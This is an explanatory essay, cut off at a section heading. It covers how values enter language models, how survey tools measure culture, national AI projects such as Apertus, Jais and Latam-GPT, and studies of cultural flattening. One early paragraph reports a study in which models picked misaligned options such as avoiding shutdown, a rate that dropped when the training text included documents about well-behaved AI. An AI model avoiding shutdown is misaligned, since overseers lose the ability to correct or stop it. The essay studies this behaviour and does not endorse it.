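# Culturally specific AI systems and the feedback between users' values and model outputs

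## How do values get into an AI system, and how can they return to it through its users?

A culturally specific AI system is one built or adapted to reflect the language, knowledge, norms or values of one nation or culture. Such systems are usually based on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek are chatbots built on LLMs. Companies offer most of them worldwide as general-purpose models that aren't designed for any one culture. A model's values start to matter when people ask it questions that have no factual answer.

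Suppose a woman is offered a good job abroad just as her widowed father falls ill and needs daily care, and she asks a chatbot whether to go. People's views on her case depend heavily on where they live. In 2018 the World Values Survey (2023) asked 3,036 people in China whether it is a child's duty to take care of an ill parent, and 98 per cent agreed. In the Netherlands in 2022, 12 per cent agreed and 54 per cent disagreed (World Values Survey, 2024). These percentages are based on raw counts of respondents and are not estimates for the whole population. If a chatbot gives the woman the same advice in both countries, the advice will sound odd in at least one of them.

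### Where values enter

Values can first enter an AI system during pretraining, when developers give the model a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters so that it predicts the next word better. Nobody labels anything as right or wrong at this stage. But if the grown children who leave home in the collection's stories and advice columns mostly flourish, and the ones who stay mostly regret it, the model will tend to complete "she should" with advice to leave.

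A small share of the training text can change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the text contained about AI systems. They then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of them a misaligned act such as avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model picked the misaligned option 45 per cent of the time. A model whose text included about 1 per cent of invented documents about well-behaved AI picked it 9 per cent of the time, and a large gap remained after both models received identical post-training. Documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect. They raised the rate to 51 per cent, and made no difference on questions they did not cover. It is a reasonable guess that text about fathers and daughters works the same way, but the experiment tested only text about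 AI.

Post-training comes next, and it usually has two parts. Developers first show the model example answers to imitate. Then they collect ratings: a person sees two answers, A and B, and picks one. A common formula for that choice is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is a score that stands for how good an answer is, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. Training pushes the model towards answers with high scores. Now suppose both drafts tell the woman to follow her own path, and one of them has better paragraphs. A rater who disagrees with both can only reward the paragraphs.

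In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through post-training, asking them 550 value-laden questions and recording how often the answers supported, opposed or stayed neutral on each topic. Training on example answers quickly set the models' stances. One small Llama model trained on real chatbot conversations became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration, with most of the change in the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on a synthetic set of instructions became 15 points more supportive. Later training on ratings usually changed the stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, although one method raised supportive answers on climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs of answers that did differ in values, training on ratings could reshape the model's stances.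 So a country that hires local raters but shows them standard pairs of answers may not change the model's values much.

The easiest way to put values into an AI system is through written instructions. The operator of a service adds these to the start of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and can use them to tell the model to remind people of their duties to their parents, or to keep its opinions to itself. For instance, in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) told three commercial models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend a decision. With that instruction, the woman would get a list of things to weigh.

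The effect of an instruction is less predictable. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) told GPT-4o to respond as someone from a given country would. Its answers for China scored 0.60 for similarity to that country's survey answers when it could only output an option number, and 0.68 when it reasoned first (higher means more similar). When it wrote editorials and radio answers on the same questions, 40 per cent of the texts for China had no classifiable stance. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the reasoning a model writes before its answer as a separate influence, alongside training and prompts. They also describe a "rigidity" in models, which drift back to favoured stances despite explicit correction.

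The last entry point is a filter, a separate check that can block or replace the user's question or the draft answer. Most filters would leave the woman's question alone. If the draft told her to emigrate because the government has let care for the elderly collapse, a political filter might delete that sentence or the whole reply. A filter controls what gets through without changing the model's leanings, and the user often cannot tell which part of the system caused an omission.

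### Four meanings of "culturally specific"

The phrase covers at least four properties, and a system can have any of them without the rest.

A user can write in Hindi or Korean and get a fluent reply, but the reply won't necessarily reflect local norms. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models and found that their answers in English, French, Italian and Portuguese mostly leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers. A language also doesn't identify a single country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) treats Egypt, Jordan and Morocco as three cases within Arabic, and Great Britain, Kenya and the United States as three within English. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) varies the language of the prompt separately from the country it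 names. This works for nine of its ten countries but not for Nigeria, where the study language is already English.

Local knowledge consists of facts, such as what home care costs in her city, whether her employer must grant leave, and whether her father could get a visa to come with her. A model can get all of these right and still treat the decision as purely a career question.

Social norms include what people in a place expect of a daughter and how bluntly one may discuss those expectations. A system could respect these norms in English, for example when serving a diaspora community, but get the visa rules wrong. Political positions are also distinct from social norms, since a chatbot could strictly follow the official line on borders and history while giving the same individualist career advice as a chatbot from California.

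Sovereign AI, meaning AI whose data, hardware, model or rules a state controls, is distinct from culturally specific AI. A ministry that runs an unmodified foreign model in its own data centre gains control, but users get the same answers they would have got anyway. A religious community that trains a model on its own teachings, using rented American servers, gets a model that reflects its values but has very little control over it. Advocates often argue for both control and cultural specificity at once, but an argument for one does not establish the other.

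### How researchers measure values

To say that a model leans towards one culture, someone has to measure the culture. Most of the research relies on two tools.

The World Values Survey has polled people in almost 100 countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed part of its data into a map with two axes. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the map's ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, views on homosexuality, views on abortion, national pride, a post-materialism index, and an autonomy index. Factor analysis, which finds a few scales along which many answers vary together, gives each respondent two scores. A country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

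The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and tracks the role of religious doctrine. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), indicates how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin, which is exactly the woman's problem. Yet none of the ten indicators covers caring for a parent, so the map measures family obligation only indirectly, through things that tend to go with it. The same account describes the drift of societies towards the secular and self-expressive corner as "emancipatory moral progression". A government that builds its own AI system to resist that drift would be unlikely to accept the description.

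Researchers place a language model on the map by treating it as one more respondent. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each model the ten questions under ten differently worded instructions and requires it to reply with only a value, without reasoning. The calculation used for countries' answers then reduces the model's answers to two scores, PC₁ and PC₂, and its coordinates are x = 1.81·PC₁ + 0.38 and y = 1.61·PC₂ − 0.01. This method compares many models with many countries quickly, but it is weak evidence about the advice a model gives. *Cultivating Pluralism* examined which answers people prefer to everyday prompts and found that the map's two dimensions did not explain the differences between countries, and that people within each country differed widely.

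The other tool comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide a person's life. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) updates his theory and arranges 19 values in a circle, where neighbours are compatible and values far apart tend to conflict. For example, wanting to choose one's own actions is more likely to conflict with following rules than with seeking novelty. The circle divides into four groups. Openness to change and self-enhancement have a personal focus (outcomes for oneself), while conservation and self-transcendence have a social focus (other people and established institutions). The job abroad appeals to achievement and stimulation, while the father invokes tradition and caring for one's own.

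Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 to 6. Some people rate everything high, so researchers look at a person's value priorities, meaning how important each value is relative to the others. Rahman and colleagues calculate a single score by subtracting the average rating for social portraits from the average for personal ones. Someone with 4.0 on personal portraits and 4.6 on social ones scores −0.6, as does someone with 3.0 and 3.6. This makes the tool sensitive to small shifts within one person, which the map is not designed to detect. Researchers can learn little from the scores about what a value requires in a given case. For example, two daughters with identical scores for caring may disagree over whether sending money home counts as caring.

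Neither tool makes a national average representative of a culture. In Germany, the World Values Survey (2023) found that 48 per cent agreed that a child has a duty to care for an ill parent and 36 per cent disagreed. The German mean on the five-point scale is about 2.9, almost exactly "neither agree nor disagree", which only 15 per cent chose. A model tuned to that average would express a neutral view that few Germans hold.

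Values also overlap considerably across countries. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared three large data sets, two of them spanning more than 60 countries each, and found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for values shared within a culture but not across cultures. Compatibly with this, Zhang and colleagues sorted some 95,000 survey respondents into five types of person and described countries as different mixtures of those types. One response is to ask first whether a country has a single consensus to copy. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) does this by labelling ten countries single-culture or multi-culture according to their ethnic diversity. That is a start, but an ethnically uniform country can still be divided between old and young, or between the devout and everyone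 else.

### The way back through users

Values can return to an AI system through its users in a four-step feedback loop. The model learns values from people, expresses them in its answers, influences users' values through those answers, and then learns again from the people it influenced. The loop is complete only if all four steps occur, and each step requires a different kind of evidence.

To learn a population's values, a model has to pick them up from that population's text, example answers and ratings. If nearly everyone in the population thinks that children owe their parents care, the model would come to favour a son or daughter staying with their father. To show this, researchers would need to compare the same model's answers before and after such training with survey data from that population. The comparison should cover the spread of opinions as well as the average.

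At the answering step, the model's lean has to appear in what the woman reads. A model that ticks "agree strongly" on a questionnaire may still give her an even-handed list, and the results of Bravansky and colleagues are a reason not to assume otherwise. Evidence for this step has to come from asking ordinary open questions of the products people use.

Influence is the hardest step to establish, because the priorities of many users like her must shift or harden, and stay that way. Rahman and colleagues had 200 American adults advise strangers on dilemmas much like hers. Those who first talked with a chatbot moved towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points, relative to people who read a fixed AI-written text, but the difference had nearly vanished by the next task. A loop needs effects that last longer, or conversations that renew them. The effect of agreement also matters, since a culturally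 specific system will often agree with its user.

Relearning happens when developers train the next model on what the influenced people write and rate. Those people's values may not need to change for this to happen. The advice that Rahman's participants wrote kept words and ideas from their own chats, so a model's emphasis can survive in text after the writer's priorities have returned to what they were. Model outputs can also be used for training directly. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that their models became neutral because the conversations they trained on came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral replies. If so, one model's habits reached the next through its saved answers, regardless of what users thought. Evidence is lacking on how much of a new model's training material carries such traces, and on whether retraining on it pushes the model further in the same direction or keeps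 it where it was. Only repeated pushes in the same direction could lead to lock-in, a state in which one set of values dominates and is very hard to dislodge. Researchers use formal models of the loop to work out when that happens.

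## Who is building national and cultural AI systems, and for what reasons?

Governments wanted AI of their own well before ChatGPT existed. In 2018 the British technology investor Ian Hogarth, in *AI Nationalism*, predicted that machine learning would unsettle relations between states by creating huge companies, destroying jobs, changing warfare and speeding up science in whichever country led. He expected states to respond with an arms race. He ranked the measures they could take roughly by how often governments had used them so far, with funding research at the top, blocking foreign takeovers further down and nationalising AI companies last. He expected governments to make more use of the measures near the bottom. Only the United States and China had leading AI companies at the time, and Hogarth wrote that if other countries became dependent on one of the two, it would be "a new kind of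 colonialism". He called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped that countries would come to treat AI as a global public good.

AI nationalism now usually means the idea that a nation should develop and control its own AI to advance its interests. An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, treats it mainly as the rhetoric of an arms race whose winner dominates everyone else. The institute's essay collection *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) applies the term to the industrial policies of many governments with quite different motives. Most of the projects below, such as a Swiss model that translates paperwork, have more modest aims than dominance.

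Builders and buyers now talk about sovereign AI more often, and they want it for different reasons. According to Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, the aim in Europe is to keep personal data at home. In the Middle East and much of Asia, the aim is to grow a local industry, while smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off. Culture isn't among these reasons, although many of the projects advertise it. How much of a culture a system can reflect depends partly on how its makers build it.

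### Models trained from scratch

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL trained Apertus from scratch with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, so they controlled every stage of its training. They released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. According to Swisscom (2025), Martin Jaggi of EPFL described it as a blueprint for a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" model. About 40 per cent of its training data is in languages other than English, compared with an estimated 10 per cent for current models, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*. The data covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh and dialects of Swiss German.

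Apertus is also Swiss in its caution with the law. Its makers designed it to take account of data protection rules and the EU's AI Act, and they train it on public data in line with copyright requirements. None of this makes its answers to family questions, such as whether a daughter should take a job abroad, distinctively Swiss. Apertus is sovereign AI much more than it is culturally specific AI, and other people can adapt it to other cultures. Singapore's SEA-LION project has already adapted it for Southeast Asian languages.

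People use Apertus, though mostly where the public doesn't see it. Swissinfo counted more than four million downloads after a year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 external deployments. The canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in several languages, benefits most. Liip, a Zurich agency, tested the model for answering citizens' questions but hasn't yet used it in a client project. CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, announced version 1.5 in July 2026, and the team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

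Some models in Jais, the Emirati family of Arabic models, were trained from scratch, while others were built on an existing model. Inception42's *Jais-13b*, released in August 2023, was trained on 72 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic and 279 billion of English and computer code. Arabic made up about a fifth of the collection, and the developers went through the Arabic text 1.6 times during training. In 2024 they also released a version based on Llama 2, a model from the American company Meta, according to the OSAI Index, a register of how open AI models are. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, or MBZUAI (2025), then announced that it and its partners, including the American chip firm Cerebras, had built Jais 2 "from the ground up". Jais 2 was trained on 600 billion Arabic tokens, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model;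 here's what Jais 2 can do* (2025).

The newest version, from October 2026, is again an adaptation, this time of a domestic model. WAM's *MBZUAI, Inception42 launch Jais 3 Arabic AI models* (2026) describes six language models with up to 375 billion parameters, all based on K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI had released a month earlier. The makers report that the largest leads open models on multi-step tasks and matches the strongest on Arabic understanding. They ran those comparisons themselves, on 24 tests that they are publishing.

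Jais is culturally specific mainly in its handling of spoken Arabic. The formal language of newspapers differs considerably from conversation in Abu Dhabi or Casablanca, and a study of 19 open models found large gaps in how well they handled five dialects, as Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's new Arabic AI can understand dialects* (2026) reports. Jais 3 can follow a speaker who starts in Emirati Arabic, borrows an English technical term and switches back, which is useful to Emirati users. But its makers train it on dialects from the Gulf to North Africa, and Arabic has more than 400 million speakers, so it would be hard to name a single culture whose norms the model should reflect.

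India's BharatGen, which the federal government launched in September 2024, stands out for its mix of training text. Researchers at IIT Bombay and other institutions trained its Param 1 model from scratch and released it in February 2025. *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Indic languages supplied 25 per cent of the data, against about 0.01 per cent in mainstream models. However, a tiny share of an enormous collection can still be a lot of text, and Param 1's 25 per cent is divided among 19 Indian language varieties. The model has 2.9 billion parameters, about one twenty-fourth as many as the larger Apertus. Its developers intend it as a base for chatbots and other applications, with particular attention to marginalised communities.

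### A regional consortium

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 with the backing of 65 institutions from 15 countries (Levy Daniel, *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*, 2026). Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, presented it as "technological and cultural sovereignty" for Latin America (El Español, *Latam GPT se hace realidad*, 2026).

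CENIA continued the pretraining of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 300 billion tokens of regional text. Many of the partners contributed text from libraries, historical archives and academic collections. The project received $550,000 in direct funding, according to Diario Financiero's *Esta semana debuta LatamGPT, el primer modelo de lenguaje creado en Chile* (2026). That figure somewhat understates the project's resources because it excludes Amazon cloud credits and the material that partners donated. The University of Tarapacá has since invested about $5 million in a cluster of Nvidia chips for later versions.

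Latam-GPT is culturally specific mostly in the knowledge it contains. Its text is mainly Spanish and Portuguese, and its developers have left most of the work on Indigenous languages for later. CENIA's general manager expects that it will take at least a decade to represent the region's diversity meaningfully, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025).

CENIA released LatamGPT's weights (its trained parameters) on 1 June 2026 without any test results, so vgaraujov, a language-model researcher, tested the model. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* compares it with Meta's own chat version of the Llama model that LatamGPT is built on, and with two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the questions were in Spanish, and the scores are percentages.

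| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (Latin American culture, 104,847 questions) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (Latin American culture, 500 questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic reasoning) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |

Compared with Llama, Latam-GPT gained about two points on regional culture and lost almost sixteen on academic reasoning. The most likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new material. vgaraujov can't confirm this because CENIA hasn't released the version from before the final stage of training. The regional gain is real but small, and it comes from tests that CENIA published. CHOCLO covers food, animals, geography, traditions and public figures, so a high score is weak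 evidence about the advice a model gives.

Few people seem to use Latam-GPT so far. LatamGPT's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face showed 891 downloads for the model in July 2026. Its makers offer it as a base for others to build on, rather than as a chatbot. One early adopter, the Chilean company Digevo, plans conversational robots for airlines and shops, according to Diario Correo's *Chile lanza Latam-GPT, el modelo de inteligencia artificial propio de América Latina*.

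The team collects training data through a public chatbot, Copuchat, which runs on OpenAI's models, as Levy Daniel points out. If the training data includes Copuchat's answers as well as users' questions, Latam-GPT could pick up some tendencies of OpenAI's models, much as Bhatia and colleagues suspect their models picked up neutrality from GPT-3.5. Chile hasn't waited for a regional alternative. El Español's *OpenAI y Chile firman un acuerdo* (2026) reports that the country signed an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 on AI in public administration.

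### Localised frontier models

Most countries can't build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in selling such models, concludes in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that countries should adapt the best model available. In February 2026 it was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. The local adaptation consists of school knowledge and, to a degree, classroom norms.

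Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate chaired by the brother of the United Arab Emirates' president, on a ChatGPT for the country's government. The chatbot was to be fluent in the local dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would make these changes in post-training, since retraining the model would cost too much, and would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the country.

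That remark about the monarchy is the clearest sign of political content in any of the projects described so far, but it comes from one anonymous person's account of what a customer hoped for. Such content would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published rules, which let localisation change ChatGPT's tone but not the balance of facts. OpenAI doesn't appear to have launched the system by November 2026. That month it signed agreements with Abu Dhabi on government services and schooling, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

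If such a version reached the public, it would start with a far larger audience than any model trained from scratch. Nearly 80 per cent of UAE residents aged 18 to 34 use ChatGPT every week, an OpenAI executive said in Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in reporting a high figure, but even half that share would be a large audience.

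Other companies besides OpenAI are suppliers of this kind. Inception42, the G42 company behind Jais, also worked with Microsoft to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on Arabic language, cultural knowledge and safety scenarios, and sells the result to governments and businesses as Seraj. Gordon reports that the state-backed Saudi company Humain introduced an Arabic model in September 2026 that the Chinese developer MiniMax had built for it.

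### The reasons builders give

The most common complaint is that existing models serve local languages badly. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI makes a Cantonese model, told Gordon that schools, hospitals and the police all work in Cantonese, so an AI that handles only English and Mandarin is of little use to them. Latin American builders point to training data. Spanish makes up about 4 per cent of the text that models usually learn from and Portuguese about 2 per cent, according to La Tercera's *LatamGPT*. CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, told Diario Financiero that, by the models' own answers, only 2 to 3 per cent of their information comes from Latin America, which has about 8 per cent of the world's people. Such answers are an unreliable guide to training data, but Latin America is surely underrepresented. Boric's example was that the world's AI systems contain plenty of information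 about the siege of Calais and little about the siege of Chillán in Chile's war of independence.

It is less clear whether this justifies a new model. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, beat Latam-GPT on one of the two cultural tests, so better general-purpose models may close part of the gap without a regional project.

Independence from foreign suppliers is a separate reason to build these systems. It has nothing to do with values, and it would apply even if ChatGPT spoke flawless Cantonese. Ting doesn't want to depend on anyone "who can turn it off", and Soto calls total reliance on foreign developers "a little naive" given world politics.

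Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, make a case based on culture. They define semantic sovereignty as a community's right and ability to have its language, culture, values and knowledge represented accurately and fairly in the digital environment. They are concerned with who decides what counts as a threat, a joke or a harm in Kannada or Amharic. A moderation system may recognise every word of a caste slur and still let it through, because its designers never gave it information about how the slur harms people. Mukherjee and Mathew give this right to communities, whether or not they have a state, and don't insist on a separate model. They think community control over pretraining would be the most direct route, but nobody has yet made the necessary investment, and they see more promise in letting native speakers write the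 principles that developers use in post-training.

Masakhane is a research foundation with over 1,000 participants from 30 African countries. According to Communications of the ACM, local communities manage its research and adapt open models such as Llama and DeepSeek to their own languages and values.

A columnist in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah (2026) goes further, arguing that only a national model, such as Turkey's state-built Bilge family, can tell the nation's true story. The columnist says a country can map its pipelines and count its imported chips but can't see its "epistemic dependency" on a foreign model, whose designers have already decided which sources it treats as authoritative, which questions it declines and which framings it makes seem normal. The columnist also warns that if they trained it on falsehoods or selective archives, the errors spread to every school and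 newsroom that relies on it.

The worry is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A state institute can select archives too, and unless it publishes its choices, Turkish citizens will know no more about them than about OpenAI's. One of the column's own examples also counts against its conclusion, because researchers at Bulgaria's INSAIT institute and ETH Zurich built MamayLM, a model designed to "think in Ukrainian". According to the column, the versions of Bilge with 1.9 billion and 27 billion parameters were finished, and a 122-billion version was still in development. None was available to the public yet, and Turkish media expected Bilge to be used first as the president's personal assistant.

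Prestige is another reason, and politicians are fairly open about it. "We are at the table, we are not the menu," Boric said at the launch of Latam-GPT, according to Diario Correo. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called Bilge an important indicator of how far the country had come. Prestige projects can still be useful. The OpenAI executive in Gulf News thought the UAE's early Arabic models had been worthwhile because they attracted researchers and engineers, who then moved on to larger projects and start-ups. Legal requirements on model outputs, as in China and Russia, are a different kind of reason, because developers there have to comply whether or not users want the product.

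### Practical objections and replies

The most basic objection is money. Gordon contrasts the roughly $250,000 that Votee spent on training its model with the tens of billions that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend. A small budget can pay for a first version, but a model needs regular updates, and the Brookings commentary expresses doubt that Latin American institutions can keep paying for them while their best researchers leave for higher salaries elsewhere. Levy Daniel notes that CENIA hadn't explained how it would fund Latam-GPT after the launch. Even in Switzerland, Apertus uses a significant share of public computing resources, and Lavrovsky concedes that people argue about this.

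Ting replies that governments, the most likely customers, don't need the most powerful models. The Brookings commentary describes a cheaper technique, low-rank adaptation, in which developers leave a finished model mostly unchanged and train small modules inserted into its layers. One shared model could then have a module for Argentine tax filings and another for Chile's public health system. Each module would take days to train instead of months.

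Cheap models tend to be weaker, and users notice. An engineer at Artificialy, a Ticino company that uses Apertus and likes it, estimated for Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Developers usually answer that they never meant to compete. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) quotes one of the model's developers to that effect, and CENIA's manager told La Tercera that Latam-GPT complements other models. This answer works for translation in a migration office, where privacy matters and the task is narrow, but less well for a project whose stated aim is to stop a region being merely a consumer of foreign AI. Levy Daniel argues that if the model can't compete, people will keep choosing the dominant ones and the region will still be a consumer.

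Some national and regional AI projects depend on foreign technology, which raises the question of how sovereign they are. Latam-GPT uses an American base model, cloud and chips. Abu Dhabi's planned one-gigawatt computing cluster has OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia among its partners, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents it as part of a programme to help governments build sovereign AI "in coordination with the U.S. government".

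Defenders reply that complete independence was never possible. Levy Daniel describes two versions of this argument. "Strategic interdependence" treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, judged by whether a state can make deliberate decisions about how it integrates, governs and uses AI. "Managed interdependence" relies on alliances and partnerships to reduce the risk at each layer, from chips to applications. Canada, for instance, isn't building a model, but its strategy for computing power specifies what it must procure at home. Gordon, taking a commercial perspective, similarly argues that sovereignty may be less about control than about having a choice of suppliers.

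Building a national AI system is a good answer to the fear of being cut off, provided the country considers what would happen if each foreign supplier withdrew. A service that runs on OpenAI's models could stop the same day. Downloaded Llama weights would keep working, though they would become outdated, and chips already installed would keep running. CENIA's reliance on Llama is therefore much safer than a ministry's reliance on a localised ChatGPT, even one that processes its data inside the country.

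Interdependence helps much less for people who worry about meaning. The Brookings commentary points out that an adapted model inherits the base model's assumptions, including how it splits words into pieces. vgaraujov suggests putting the effort into data instead. Strong open models replace each other quickly, but a well-curated regional collection can shape both current and future models, including the ones people already use. The drawback is that foreign companies would decide whether and how to use the collection.

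## Do general-purpose models flatten cultural differences, and does adapting them help?

Much of the cultural case for national AI systems rests on the claim that general-purpose models have a cultural skew, meaning their answers match some cultures' values more closely than others'. If users could remove this skew by adding a sentence to their prompts, a country that worried only about values would have little reason to pay for its own model.

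A model can also flatten cultural differences, which is a separate fault from leaning towards one culture's values by default. A model that leans towards Swedish values might still describe Jordanian values accurately when asked. It flattens the difference if its answers for Jordan and Sweden are more alike than the answers Jordanians and Swedes actually give.

### Where the models land

Researchers usually test a model for cultural skew with a survey audit, in which they give it survey questions and measure how far its answers are from those of people in each country. Tao, Viberg and colleagues carried out the best-known audit in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), and later extended it to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and used its answers to place it on the World Values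 Survey's cultural map.

The distance between a model and a country on the map is the ordinary straight-line one,

d = √[(x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²],

where x_m and y_m are the model's coordinates and x_c and y_c are the country's.

GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland and 0.45 from the Netherlands, but 4.10 from Jordan and 3.95 from Ghana. Those of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo were closest to Sweden and further from Jordan, at 5.14. All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression values, which are associated with tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The answers varied more on the scale from traditional to secular values, with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues couldn't tell whether the skew came from the training text, the American developers or their own decision to ask every question in English.

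Newer models show the same skew. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* repeated the audit in 2026 with twelve models, and all ten that answered enough questions to be placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half. Four of the ten were Chinese, so American developers are unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the questions were again in English. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, still found distinct cultural perspectives in the outputs of ChatGPT and the Chinese ErnieBot. Censorship can add further differences on political topics.

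*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) has more direct evidence of flattening. The models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of the scale on nearly all of six cultural dimensions, and looked markedly different from the countries' real scores. Measuring only the distance between a model's answers and a country's real scores can hide flattening, because a model that always answers near the global average will seem well aligned with any country that is also near the average.

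### What happens to people's texts

A model's position on a cultural map reveals little about how it changes people's writing. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report tests from 2021 on an early version of GPT-3, before OpenAI had given it much post-training. They asked it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical texts, then checked whether the summaries expressed different values from the originals, a change they call value drift.

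In one test, GPT-3 summarized a passage from Australia's 1996 firearms law, which treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. The summary predicted the confiscation of all firearms and "the end of the right to self-defense", and urged Australians to tell their representatives to vote against the bill. In other tests, GPT-3 turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique into dating advice that assumed fixed differences between the sexes, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a call for immigration control. It better preserved the values in documents from United Nations bodies, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the wording.

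These examples don't show how often the problem occurred, because the team ran each English text only six times and chose outputs that illustrate it. The model had also been trained to do little except continue text, about 93 per cent of it English. One of the two prompts was "TL;DR", an abbreviation that often introduces a blunt summary in an internet forum, so an angry post about gun rights was a plausible continuation. A present-day chatbot would probably summarise the passage correctly. Still, the firearms case is a clear example of a model's training overriding the values in the text it was supposed to summarise.

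Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether writing with AI makes people's writing more Western. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had spent their whole lives in their own country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to write with GPT-4o, which offered suggestions they could accept as they typed. GPT-4o was not instructed to be American, but its first suggestion to Indians was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

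To compare the essays, the researchers converted each one into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 when neither group had AI and 0.54 when both did, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. To see which group had moved towards the other, the researchers also compared essays when only one group had AI. AI suggestions made Indians' essays more similar to Americans' unaided essays by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' essays more similar to Indians' unaided essays by 0.12.

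A simple program correctly guessed the writer's country for 90.6 per cent of essays written without AI suggestions and 83.5 per cent of those written with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The emails contained no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, so the suggestions had probably changed people's style as well as their subject matter. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, mentioned lamps and fireworks but not the worship, and called Diwali a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

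I think most readers would find the direction of this effect convincing, but its size is uncertain. The significance tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although the pairs come from 118 people and each essay appears in many pairs. The suggestions also made Americans write more like one another, so part of the convergence is a general loss of variety unrelated to the West. The experiment measured only texts, and an Indian who accepts a bland sentence about Diwali hasn't necessarily come to feel differently about the festival.

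### Prompting by country and by language

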